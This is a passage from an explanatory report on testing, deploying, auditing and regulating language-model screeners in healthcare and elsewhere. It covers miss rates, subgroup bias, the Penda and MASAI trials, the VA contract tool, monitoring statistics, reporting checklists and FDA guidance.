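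More realistic prompts may also reveal larger gaps. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic hiring context produced differences of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female applicants. Simple instructions against bias didn't prevent these differences. Published results differ even on which group benefits, so an employer should test the prompt, model and output it will use.

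### What New York City's law measures

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias. For tools that select applicants, the auditor calculates the share selected in each group and divides it by the share in the group selected most often. The result, called the impact ratio, does not measure how often the tool makes errors.

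Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 40 in each group are qualified. The screener selects 20 men, all of whom are qualified, and 20 women, of whom only 5 are qualified. The impact ratio is 1.0, but the screener misses 50% of the qualified men and 87.5% of the qualified women. Selection rates can also differ when error rates are the same, if the groups contain different shares of qualified applicants.

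Selection rates are much easier to obtain than miss rates, because an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job. To estimate miss rates, the employer would need experts to review a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the screener's decision, as in the health service's audit of cleared messages.

### Searching for groups nobody named

The groups with the highest miss rates may be ones that nobody thought to test, such as older patients who write short messages at night. But if the service divides its 1,000 urgent messages into 50 groups of 20, and the true miss rate is 10% in every group, the worst group's measured miss rate will average about 27% by chance alone.

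A safer approach is to search in one part of the data and test the findings in another:

1. Split the labelled urgent messages at random into two halves, keeping each patient's messages together.
2. In the first half, use a simple method such as a decision tree to find combinations of age, language, message length and other details that predict a miss.
3. Choose a few groups that are large enough to test and have high miss rates.
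4. Measure their miss rates in the second half, and correct for the number of groups tested there.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of tests. With three tests, each needs a p-value below 1.7%. When Gao and colleagues applied it to their 14 models, two of the racial gaps were no longer significant. Vohra and Ravikiran used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of reported findings that are false.

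The service can try hundreds of combinations in the first half and still correct for only three tests in the second. But each half contains only about 50 misses, so the service will detect only large gaps in fairly common groups. If a group looks worrying but is too small to test, the service can collect more labelled messages from it.

A predicted result carries more weight than a pattern noticed afterwards. Young and Matthews predicted that chest pain and psychiatric complaints would show the largest gaps between the sexes. In DeepSeek and Gemini, the two models that under-triaged women overall, the prediction held for chest pain but not for psychiatric complaints. By contrast, GPT-4.1 Nano's under-triage of Asian men relative to Asian women could easily be due to chance, because the study covered 25 combinations of model and race.

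### When records don't show the group

Many services don't record patients' ethnicity or first language. A counterfactual test still works, because the researchers choose these details themselves. To compare miss rates, the service could ask patients in its test set to volunteer this information, and withhold it from the screener and the people who label the messages. Patients who decline may differ from those who answer, so the service should report their miss rate separately.

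Sometimes the service can estimate group membership instead, for example from surnames and postcodes. Mistakes in these estimates usually make gaps look smaller. Suppose the screener misses 20% of a group's urgent messages and 10% of everyone else's. If 30% of the people the service assigns to the group don't belong to it, and their miss rate is the usual 10%, the group's measured miss rate will be 17%. The service should check its estimates against a sample of people who have stated their group, and should never use the estimates to make decisions about individuals.

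Privacy law can also restrict this work. EU data-protection law gives special protection to some personal data, including ethnicity, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to use specially protected data to detect and correct bias. Amendments that came into force in 2026 extend this permission to more AI models and systems, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

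The use must still be strictly necessary, so an organisation has to consider non-sensitive or synthetic data first. Synthetic data may be enough for a name-swap test, but it can't be used to measure how often a screener misses urgent messages from real patients in each group. An organisation that does use sensitive data must replace direct identifiers, control access, limit sharing and delete the data in good time. The amendment doesn't require anyone to look for bias.

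## Trying the screener in real use and monitoring it

A test set can show how often the frozen screener misses urgent messages, but not what the nurse will do with its answers or how next year's messages will differ. The health service can find out in three stages, relying on the screener a little more at each.

| Stage | Who reads the cleared messages | What it can show that a test set can't |
|---|---|---|
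| Silent running | The nurse, as before | Performance on today's messages, technical failures |
| Limited use | A second person, the same day | How staff react to the labels |
| Controlled trial | Nobody, apart from audits | Whether patients end up better or worse off |

### Running silently

In silent running, the screener processes every message as it arrives and stores its answers where the staff can't see them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes such a "shadow mode" at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Penda's tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during a visit. It showed green for no concerns, yellow for advice, and red for a serious problem that the clinician had to acknowledge. Half of the clinicians used the tool. For the other half it ran silently, so the researchers knew which alerts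 those clinicians would have received.

Three months of silent running would cover 25,000 messages, about 250 of them urgent. The nurse sorts them without seeing the screener's answers, so the answers can't influence her or him. But the nurse also misses some urgent messages, so an expert should review every message on which the nurse and the screener disagree, about 27 a day, and a random sample of those on which they agree.

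The expert should review the disagreements the same day. At Penda, the silent tool raised several red alerts about a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate. The clinician couldn't see the alerts, and the patient died. The researchers judged that the alerts might have prevented the lapse in care if the clinician had seen and followed them.

Running a screener on the full volume of cases can also expose technical problems. Penda's tool became too slow to be useful when many clinicians used it at once, a problem that had not appeared in tests before the launch.

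### Limited use with every cleared case checked

Next, one clinic starts using the labels while a second person reads every cleared message the same day, without knowing how the screener labelled it, so the service finds most misses before they harm anyone. If the clinic receives a tenth of the service's messages, it will get only about 25 urgent ones in three months, so this stage is better for studying the staff than for measuring the miss rate.

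Google took similar precautions with AMIE, a chatbot that interviews patients before an urgent appointment. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) started with ten patients at a Boston clinic, then paused to review all the data before recruiting more. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it. A pilot with ten patients can reliably reveal only common problems. Even a problem that affects a quarter of patients has a 6% chance of not appearing.

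In the first month of use at Penda, clinicians often didn't act on the tool's alerts. They left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same share as clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then made the tool more reliable, coached clinicians and told them how they compared with their colleagues. That share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

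### How staff change the miss rate

A "cleared" label can make a person less likely to notice a problem. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians using a decision aid were right 62.5% of the time when its suggestion was correct and 40.0% when it was wrong. Some of that gap may be because the cases the aid got wrong were also harder for people. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews other studies in which wrong AI advice made clinicians less accurate, but notes that most were small or not randomised.

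Suppose the nurse reads all 100,000 messages with the screener's labels visible. The flags help, so the nurse misses only 1% of the 900 flagged urgent messages, or 9. Without the screener, the nurse would miss 50 urgent messages in total. Showing the labels therefore increases the number of missed urgent messages if the nurse overlooks more than 41 of the 100 the screener cleared.

At Penda, physicians who later reviewed the notes found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of visits where the tool's final label for the diagnosis was green, compared with 46.2% where it was red. These rates are rough because the reviewers often disagreed about what counted as an error. Still, a clinician who treated green as proof of a correct diagnosis would often have been wrong.

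Frequent false alarms cause the opposite problem, because people stop taking flags seriously. Only 8% of the health service's flagged messages are urgent. If the screener filters messages before the nurse reads them, false alarms that raise the nurse's miss rate on flagged urgent messages from 5% to 15% would increase total misses from 145 to 235 a year, even though the screener's measured sensitivity would stay at 90%.

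A later trial at Penda shows how often clinicians disregard good advice. For *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the experts considered 72% of these decisions unjustified.

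Penda had already tried to reduce alert fatigue. Early versions of the tool showed red whenever the patient's history lacked certain details, so the developers relaxed that rule. They also moved less serious concerns to a yellow bell that clinicians could ignore.

### Showing the model's confidence

People are poor at judging from a model's explanation whether its answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 301 people saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini and estimated how likely each was to be correct. With the models' ordinary explanations, the area under the curve for people's estimates was 0.59 to 0.60, barely better than chance. The models' internal probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions.

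Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People also trusted an answer much less if it began "I am not sure" than if it began "I am sure". When the researchers analysed only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

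However, the matched wording didn't help people answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. A nurse who can reread a message or phone the patient may benefit more from knowing that the model is unsure.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested ways of displaying confidence. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on the words the model was unsure of.

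The shaded words made people agree with the model more often. The other two displays didn't, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw scores for each step also did fewer web searches and checked fewer links, apparently relying on the scores instead. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The three displays calculated uncertainty in different ways, so the quality of the scores may explain part of the difference.

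More detail about uncertainty can therefore make people less careful. During limited use, the health service could show some randomly chosen nurses a recalibrated probability and the others only the label, then compare how many urgent messages each group misses.

### Measuring misses through later outcomes

The best example of a controlled trial that counted misses is from breast cancer screening. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI, which was not a language model, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest.

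The researchers couldn't biopsy every woman with a clear mammogram to look for missed cancers, so they counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one. According to Sánchez, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, or about 82 and 93 cancers. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This is good evidence that AI support didn't increase interval cancers by much more than 18%, but it doesn't prove that AI support reduced them. Radiologists' reading work fell by 44% with AI support.

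The trial also calculated sensitivity, the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. The published rates imply about 338 out of 420 with AI support (80.5%) and 262 out of 355 without it (73.8%). Most of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78%. Some of the extra cancers may never have caused harm, and MASAI didn't measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The number of interval cancers is therefore a better guide to harmful misses than sensitivity is.

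At least one radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial doesn't show that an AI can safely clear cases alone. Later outcomes take years to collect. Recruitment ended in December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the interval-cancer results came out in January 2026. *Performance of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening programmes* (2025) reviewed 31 studies and found that several major ones still lacked complete follow-up.

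The health service could similarly count emergency hospital visits in the week after a message. Suppose it randomly assigns half of a year's messages to the nurse alone and half to the screener followed by the nurse. It would expect about 25 missed urgent messages in the first group and 72 in the second. But if only one miss in ten leads to an emergency visit, it would see two or three such visits in the first group and seven in the second, too few to compare reliably. Experts should therefore also read a random sample of the cleared messages in both groups.

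### Field studies of language models

The studies at Penda and in Boston provide some of the best evidence on language models in real clinics.

| | Penda, 2025 study | Penda, 2026 trial | AMIE, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Nearly 40,000 visits | 9,691 patients | 98 patients |
| Comparison group | Clinicians without the tool | Clinicians without the tool | None |
| Main result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without | No chat stopped for safety |

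In the 2025 study, physicians looked for errors in notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may reflect better record-keeping. Patients didn't report significantly better recovery. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and helped analyse it.

The 2026 trial measured what happened to patients over 14 days. Treatment failed slightly more often with the tool, but after adjusting for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with it, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the result because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the other. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, but a small benefit or a slight harm is possible.

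The trial provided even less evidence about rare harms. Fourteen patients in the group with the tool died or went into hospital, compared with 17 in the other group. Agweyu and colleagues cite a calculation that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

In the AMIE study, the chatbot's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90% of patients, and its first suggestion was right for 56%. None of the 98 chats was stopped for safety, so the 95% upper limit on the rate of safety stops is about 3%. This limit is almost no evidence about missed emergencies, because clinic staff had already excluded patients who needed emergency care. The supervising physicians also stepped in without stopping the chat. Brodeur and colleagues describe three such cases, one of them to rule out a possible emergency, while Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot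 took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports as many as six.

None of these studies let a language model turn patients away without a clinician seeing them. They provide some support for using a model as a second reader, but don't show that it can safely clear cases nobody else will read.

### Sorting contracts at Veterans Affairs

In March 2025, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former soldiers, used a language model to look for contracts it could cancel. ProPublica reported that Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency, finished the first version of the tool on his second day in the job. He had no experience in health care or government. The tool labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning that the VA could do without them.

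The tool read only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and its prompt didn't explain which services a hospital needs. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica's analysis of the prompts describes a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. The model failed to extract any details from it but still labeled it "munchable". The prompt's only corrections for past errors addressed contracts the tool had failed to flag.

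The dangerous error here was a false alarm, because a flag could lead to patients losing a service they needed. Lavingia said that people reviewed every contract before cancelling it and that VA staff corrected the wrong values. The VA said its experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. But a human check gives little protection when staff have little time or space to defend a contract. Employees told ProPublica that in an earlier round of cuts they sometimes had only hours to do so, and an internal email limited the justification to 255 characters.

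ProPublica found at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. Nobody outside the department knows how many cancellations the tool caused. Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee later counted 655 cancelled contracts and found significant errors in the VA's lists, according to ProPublica. A short silent run could have revealed the wrong values, since the correct ones were in a public database.

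### Setting alarm limits

A screener that did well in a trial can still get worse when the model, the prompt, the patients or the staff change. The service therefore needs to audit random samples of cleared messages for as long as it uses the screener, and to decide in advance how many misses should trigger an alarm.

Suppose the service has a better screener that misses 5% of urgent messages, and it wants to notice if the rate rises to 10%. If it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the number of verified urgent messages it needs is about

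n = [1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.10 × 0.90)]² ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)²

or about 150. Among 150 urgent messages, the service would normally expect seven or eight misses. An alarm at 13 misses has a 4% chance of being false and a 75% chance of detecting the rise. Lowering the limit to 12 changes these chances to 7% and 83%.

To find 150 urgent messages, the service would have to read about 15,000 random ones, which would take 500 hours. If staff already read all the flagged messages, the service can audit only the cleared ones, but it would still need to check about 16,000 of them. If it checked 3,000 a year, it would take more than five years to notice that the miss rate had doubled.

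Targeted audits are much faster. If misses are as concentrated as in the earlier audit example, checking about 1,200 of the highest-scoring cleared messages gives a similar chance of noticing the rise, though the service still has to sample the other cleared messages.

Repeated checks produce more false alarms. If each monthly check has a 4% chance of a false alarm, the service has a 39% chance of at least one a year. A CUSUM chart keeps a running total that changes as each result arrives. For the rates in this example, each miss adds 0.69 to the total and each urgent message caught subtracts 0.054, but the total never falls below zero. If the alarm is set at 3, five misses in quick succession will trigger it. By a standard approximation, the chart would detect a rise to 10% after roughly 110 verified urgent messages on average, and would raise a false alarm no more than about once per 1,000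 such messages.

### Retesting after every change

The service should run every new model or prompt on a stored test set before using it, and compare the old and new versions message by message. Suppose the old version misses 10 of 200 urgent messages and the new one misses 17. If each version had been tested on a different set of messages, chance could easily explain the difference. But if both were tested on the same messages, and the new version missed eight that the old one caught and caught only one that the old one missed, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time.

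Models can change during a study. After 50 AMIE chats, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow. They expected little loss of quality, but the results for the 98 patients combine two systems.

An update can also improve results on easy cases without helping on hard ones. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the AI version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figure was about 45% with both versions. The stored test set should therefore include urgent messages that earlier versions or the staff missed.

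The cases can change too, sometimes because of the screener itself. At Penda, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% as clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. After Lavingia published the VA code, contractors contacted him to find out how to keep their contracts. Patients might likewise learn which words get a quick reply, so the service should regularly add recent messages to its test set.

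Some checks need no labels. The health service can expect about 208 flagged messages a week, and chance alone will rarely take that number below 167 or above 249. A number outside this range may mean that the software has failed or that patients are writing about something new. But a normal number is only weak evidence that the screener is missing few messages, since even halving its sensitivity would barely change how many it flags.

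The service should also decide before launch who can switch the screener off and what happens next. After an alarm, the service could return to the previous version if that version is still available and passes a retest on recent messages. Otherwise the nurse would have to go back to reading every message, which takes about 64 hours a week instead of 7, so the service needs to plan beforehand how to find the extra time.

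## Reporting the error rates, and what standards and regulators ask for

Readers can check a published miss rate only if they can see the counts behind it. Madeyski and colleagues reviewed 29 papers that tested language models for literature screening, and most of them left out the counts.

| Reported in the paper or its supplement | Papers (of 29) |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity or a related measure | 25 |
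| Accuracy | 17 |
| All four counts (positives flagged and cleared, negatives flagged and cleared) | 7 |
| A confidence interval or other measure of spread | 7 |
| How often the output fitted no label | 3 |

Another four papers gave enough other figures to work out the counts. Five papers claimed that the model saved work, but none weighed the consequences of missed papers against the work saved. The 29 papers are a convenience sample, and most date from 2023 and 2024, so newer studies may report more.

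The counts matter because a single summary figure can make a poor screener look good. Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed a benchmark in which nine models screened papers for 24 software-engineering reviews. One review had 9,695 candidate papers, of which 515 were relevant.

| Model | Relevant papers missed | Irrelevant papers flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 326 (63.3%) | 213 | 94.4% |
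| GPT-4.1 mini | 226 (43.9%) | 331 | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 30 (5.8%) | 1,743 | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 10 (1.9%) | 7,598 | 21.5% |

A reader who saw only the accuracy column would choose the model that lost almost two thirds of the evidence. Madeyski and colleagues suggest ranking models by a weighted version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the decisions match the right answers. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect decisions. The weighted version counts each positive case w times:

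coefficient = w × (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(w·TP + FP) × (w·TP + w·FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + w·FN)]

TP and FN are the positive cases that the screener flags and clears, respectively, and FP and TN are the corresponding negative cases. With the default weight of 10, GPT-4o scores highest, at 0.72. The health service's screener, with 90% sensitivity and specificity, scores 0.26 without the weight and 0.61 with it, so the score means little unless the weight is reported too.

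The weighted coefficient can also be higher for the worse threshold, even though it is meant to reflect how bad each kind of error is. In another review, a stricter threshold added 2 misses and removed 18 false alarms. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the stricter threshold is slightly worse (a weighted total of 177 compared with 175), but its coefficient is much higher (0.33 compared with 0.20). With the four counts, readers can weight the errors themselves.

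If researchers draw their test cases at random from a fixed pile, the random draw justifies an interval based on the binomial distribution for that pile, however similar the cases are. Madeyski and colleagues advise against such intervals because the papers in a review are not independent of each other. They are right, though, that no interval is needed when people have labelled every paper in a review and the question is only how the model did on that review.

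Medical studies of language models often omit the prompts they used, so nobody can repeat the tests. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* covers eight studies, none of which published its prompts in full. Three gave no information about their prompts. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* found that studies of kidney medicine also omitted prompts, and that few of them addressed fairness.

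### A model report

Suppose the health service wants to know whether the screener can clear messages without anyone else reading them. It tests the screener on 20,000 randomly chosen messages, of which 200 turn out to be urgent. A one-page report could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Model X, version of 2 March 2026; prompt 14, published in full; temperature 0; one run per message; flags at a raw score of 0.2 or more |
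| Proposed role | Clearing messages before the nurse's first reading |
| Limit, set on 16 March 2026 | Upper end of the 95% interval for the miss rate no higher than 10% |
| Cases | 20,000 random messages from adult patients, April to September 2026; none from patients in the tuning set |
| Reference standard | Need for a same-day reply, judged by two clinicians without access to the screener's output; a third settled disagreements |
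| Miss rate | 20 of 200 urgent messages, or 10% (95% interval 6% to 15%) |
| Nurse's miss rate, same messages | 10 of 200, or 5% (2% to 9%) |
| Agreed and disputed cases | 6 of 160 missed where both clinicians chose "urgent"; 14 of 40 missed where they disagreed |
| Share referred to a person | 2,160 messages (10.8%), including 40 whose output fitted no label |
| Calibration of the recalibrated probability of urgency | Cleared messages: 16 urgent expected, 20 found. Flagged messages: 179 expected, 180 found |
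| Groups | Second-language writers: 3 of 10 missed (7% to 65%). Everyone else: 17 of 190 missed (5% to 14%) |
| Decision | Over the limit. Use as a second reader only; the nurse still reads every message |
| Retesting | Before any change of model, prompt or threshold; after an audit alarm; otherwise every year |

| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 1,980 | 2,160 |
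| Cleared | 20 | 17,820 | 17,840 |
| Total | 200 | 19,800 | 20,000 |

A report can be complete even if the screener it describes fails. Good reporting lets readers see how well a system performs, but it doesn't make the system safer.

Ten urgent messages from second-language writers are too few for a comparison, so the service should add that it is collecting more. If it describes the screener as "well calibrated", it should also give the counts, because the 20 urgent messages among the cleared ones are consistent with a true average of about 12 to 31.

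### What the reporting guidelines cover

Researchers have several checklists for reporting such a test. The table shows how fully the main requirements of four cover the figures that matter most in screening.

| Guideline | Written for | Intervals | Results by group | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | Diagnostic accuracy studies of AI | Yes | Bias and fairness in general | Not by name |
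| TRIPOD-LLM | Health studies that use language models | Not by name | Bias and fairness in general | Not by name |
| CHART | Studies of chatbots that give health advice | Not by name | Not by name | Not by name |
| RAISE | Use of AI in evidence synthesis | Not in the joint statement's key points | Not in the key points | Not in the key points |

STARD-AI is the closest match for a screening test. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) adds or modifies 18 items in the 2015 STARD checklist. The older checklist already required a table of test results against the reference standard, and accuracy estimates with a measure of precision such as a 95% interval. Researchers also had to explain how they chose the threshold and whether they chose it in advance. The new and modified items cover the data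 sets, the AI system and how the researchers tested it, and algorithmic bias and fairness. A study could probably meet the fairness item without publishing a miss rate for each group.

*Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* warns that the extra items in STARD-AI may discourage researchers from using it, and that the guideline lacks detailed instructions for authors.

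TRIPOD-LLM has 19 main items and 50 sub-items, and which ones apply depends on the type of study. They cover the model version, the prompts and settings, the people who labelled the data, and code sharing. Researchers are largely free to choose their performance measures, so a study can apparently comply without testing calibration. TRIPOD-LLM extends TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 guideline for prediction models, which lists calibration among the performance measures and calls for confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. A service whose screener returns probabilities should therefore use both guidelines.

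CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, is most useful for tests like those of ChatGPT Health, where question wording and answer format can change the result. In *From Divergent Guidelines to Delphi-Ready Items*, the researchers used CHART to document the model's identifiers and intended use, the prompts and queries, how they evaluated performance, human oversight, and limitations specific to AI.

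RAISE (Responsible AI use in evidence synthesis) is broader than the other three because it covers how reviewers, developers and publishers should behave as well as what they should report. More than 30 people from evidence-synthesis organisations contributed to it, and it has grown from one paper in 2024 to three, according to slides published by the National Academies. Cochrane and three similar organisations endorsed it in a joint statement in 2025. According to a summary on the UBC Wiki, authors may use AI if they show that it doesn't compromise the rigour of their review, and they must fully report any AI that makes or suggests judgements.

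That puts the burden of proof on authors, but the key points don't specify how low a miss rate would count as proof. The same slides list what counts as "acceptable validation" of an AI tool as a topic for discussion. Cochrane's thresholds for dropping tools from its own study are one attempt to define this.

A checklist also has little effect if researchers ignore it, and only one of the eight studies of cancer chatbots cited a reporting guideline for language models. Journals could require a completed checklist with each submission, and Madeyski and colleagues want them to require the four counts as well.

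### Which screeners the FDA regulates

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose or treat disease. Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The software must meet all four of these conditions:

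1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from medical instruments.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms or test results.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional doesn't mainly rely on the software.

A screener that highlights urgent messages for a nurse who reads every message might qualify. A screener that clears messages no one has read probably would not, because no professional reviews its reasons for clearing them.

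The FDA considers that software for time-critical decisions fails the fourth condition, but it hasn't defined "time-critical", as the law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). In one of the FDA's examples, software estimates a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts. The agency doesn't intend to enforce its device rules for that software, but if the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it remains a regulated device. A screener that looks for messages needing a same-day reply seems closer to the second case.

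The January 2026 revision relaxed one rule that affects triage. The 2022 version required software to offer a list of options. The FDA now won't enforce its device rules just because a tool gives a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. Covington points out that the FDA doesn't explain how a developer should decide whether only one recommendation is appropriate. The guidance also doesn't specifically address AI, and it doesn't cover tools that patients use directly, such as symptom checkers. It gives no maximum miss rate because it is about which software the agency oversees.

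### The August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA came closer to the subject of error rates in August, when it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. Responses were due by 19 October. The paper stresses that it is not guidance and doesn't set out what evidence the agency will expect.

The paper proposes a grid for judging risk. One axis is how independently the software acts, and the other is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes the four positions on the first axis:

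| Position | Example |
|---|---|
| Gives information without directing action | A score for the risk of a future heart problem |
| Gives information that directs action | A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care |
| Acts under a clinician's supervision | Starting a set of clinical orders that a clinician oversees |
| Acts with full autonomy | Prescribing a drug with no clinician involved |

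The second axis can matter as much as the first. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with the same supervision. A screener that clears urgent messages unread would probably rank high on both axes, because no clinician supervises it and a miss can be fatal. Adding "talk to your doctor" to the output wouldn't lower its position, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

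For testing before release, the FDA takes its model from the way doctors qualify, with exams followed by supervised practice. The "exam" has ten possible parts, and a developer would use those that suit the device. Four of them cover most of what a screening test should measure:

- recognising emergencies, with both too little and too much escalation counted as failures
- calibration and uncertainty, with false confidence counted as a safety failure
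- consistency over repeated runs, rewordings and long conversations
- performance in different groups, including people with different dialects and levels of literacy

This list is more demanding than any of the four reporting guidelines because it includes calibration under safety. The tests would apply to the finished product, including its prompts and settings, not just the underlying model. Independent experts would judge the answers against criteria set beforehand, and the FDA is open to a language model doing the judging if it is equally independent. A developer might then test the product silently on real cases or, for the riskiest uses, in a clinical trial.

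The FDA's discussion paper sets no passing thresholds. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that it doesn't state how much evidence each part of the grid would require. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the FDA doesn't discuss how developers should set their acceptance criteria, a question that arguably comes before any discussion of testing. Covington expects formal guidance to take months or years, since the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices led to its main guidance only years later.

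### Less evidence before release, more monitoring after

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release if developers monitor their products more closely afterwards. It suggests three kinds of monitoring: repeating the original tests, having clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for signs that performance is getting worse.

Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications for device makers, strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study before release tests one version on one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. Lenz doubts the agency will follow through, because it has suggested similar trades before and been reluctant to make them. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are still too loose.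 Owens has also found that vendors don't always keep their products working well.

The argument for monitoring is weaker for missed cases than Innolitics suggests. As in the health service's case, a small random audit can take years to show that the miss rate has doubled, and a product could harm many patients in that time. Monitoring could replace some of the earlier evidence only if the FDA required large or well-targeted audits of cleared cases, or if clinicians kept reading those cases during the first months of use.

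The agency is already trying a version of this approach. In a pilot called TEMPO, companies collect data from real patients without first getting the usual authorisation. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

### The UpDoc clearance

According to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc announced in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared what the company described as the first medical software with language models that talk to patients. The only clearance on the public record at that point dated from December 2025 and covers a much narrower product than the announcement might suggest.

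UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A clinician sets the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rules for changing the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the software calculates the next dose from the clinician's rules. FDA (2025) states that UpDoc "does not interpret or diagnose symptoms". If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

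The company didn't have to show how well the product works in patients because it used a route for devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market, in this case an older insulin calculator. FDA records that "no clinical testing was performed". FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes tests of the software and of whether people could use it safely, and it requires any later changes to keep the fixed dosing logic.

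Neither document mentions a language model. In September, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI. This conflicts with the company's description. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) concludes that the language model probably handles only the conversation, which might explain why the agency doesn't count the product as a generative AI device. Innolitics also thought the announcement might have referred to a newer clearance that was not yet public.

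If the language model does only that, the most important error is failing to record something the patient said. For example, a patient might mention feeling shaky in the middle of a long answer, and the software might calculate a dose as if there were no symptoms. This would count as a miss, as the term is used for screeners, but the public documents don't report how often it happens. The clearance is therefore not a precedent for a language model that decides which patients need urgent care.

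### The EU's accuracy duties

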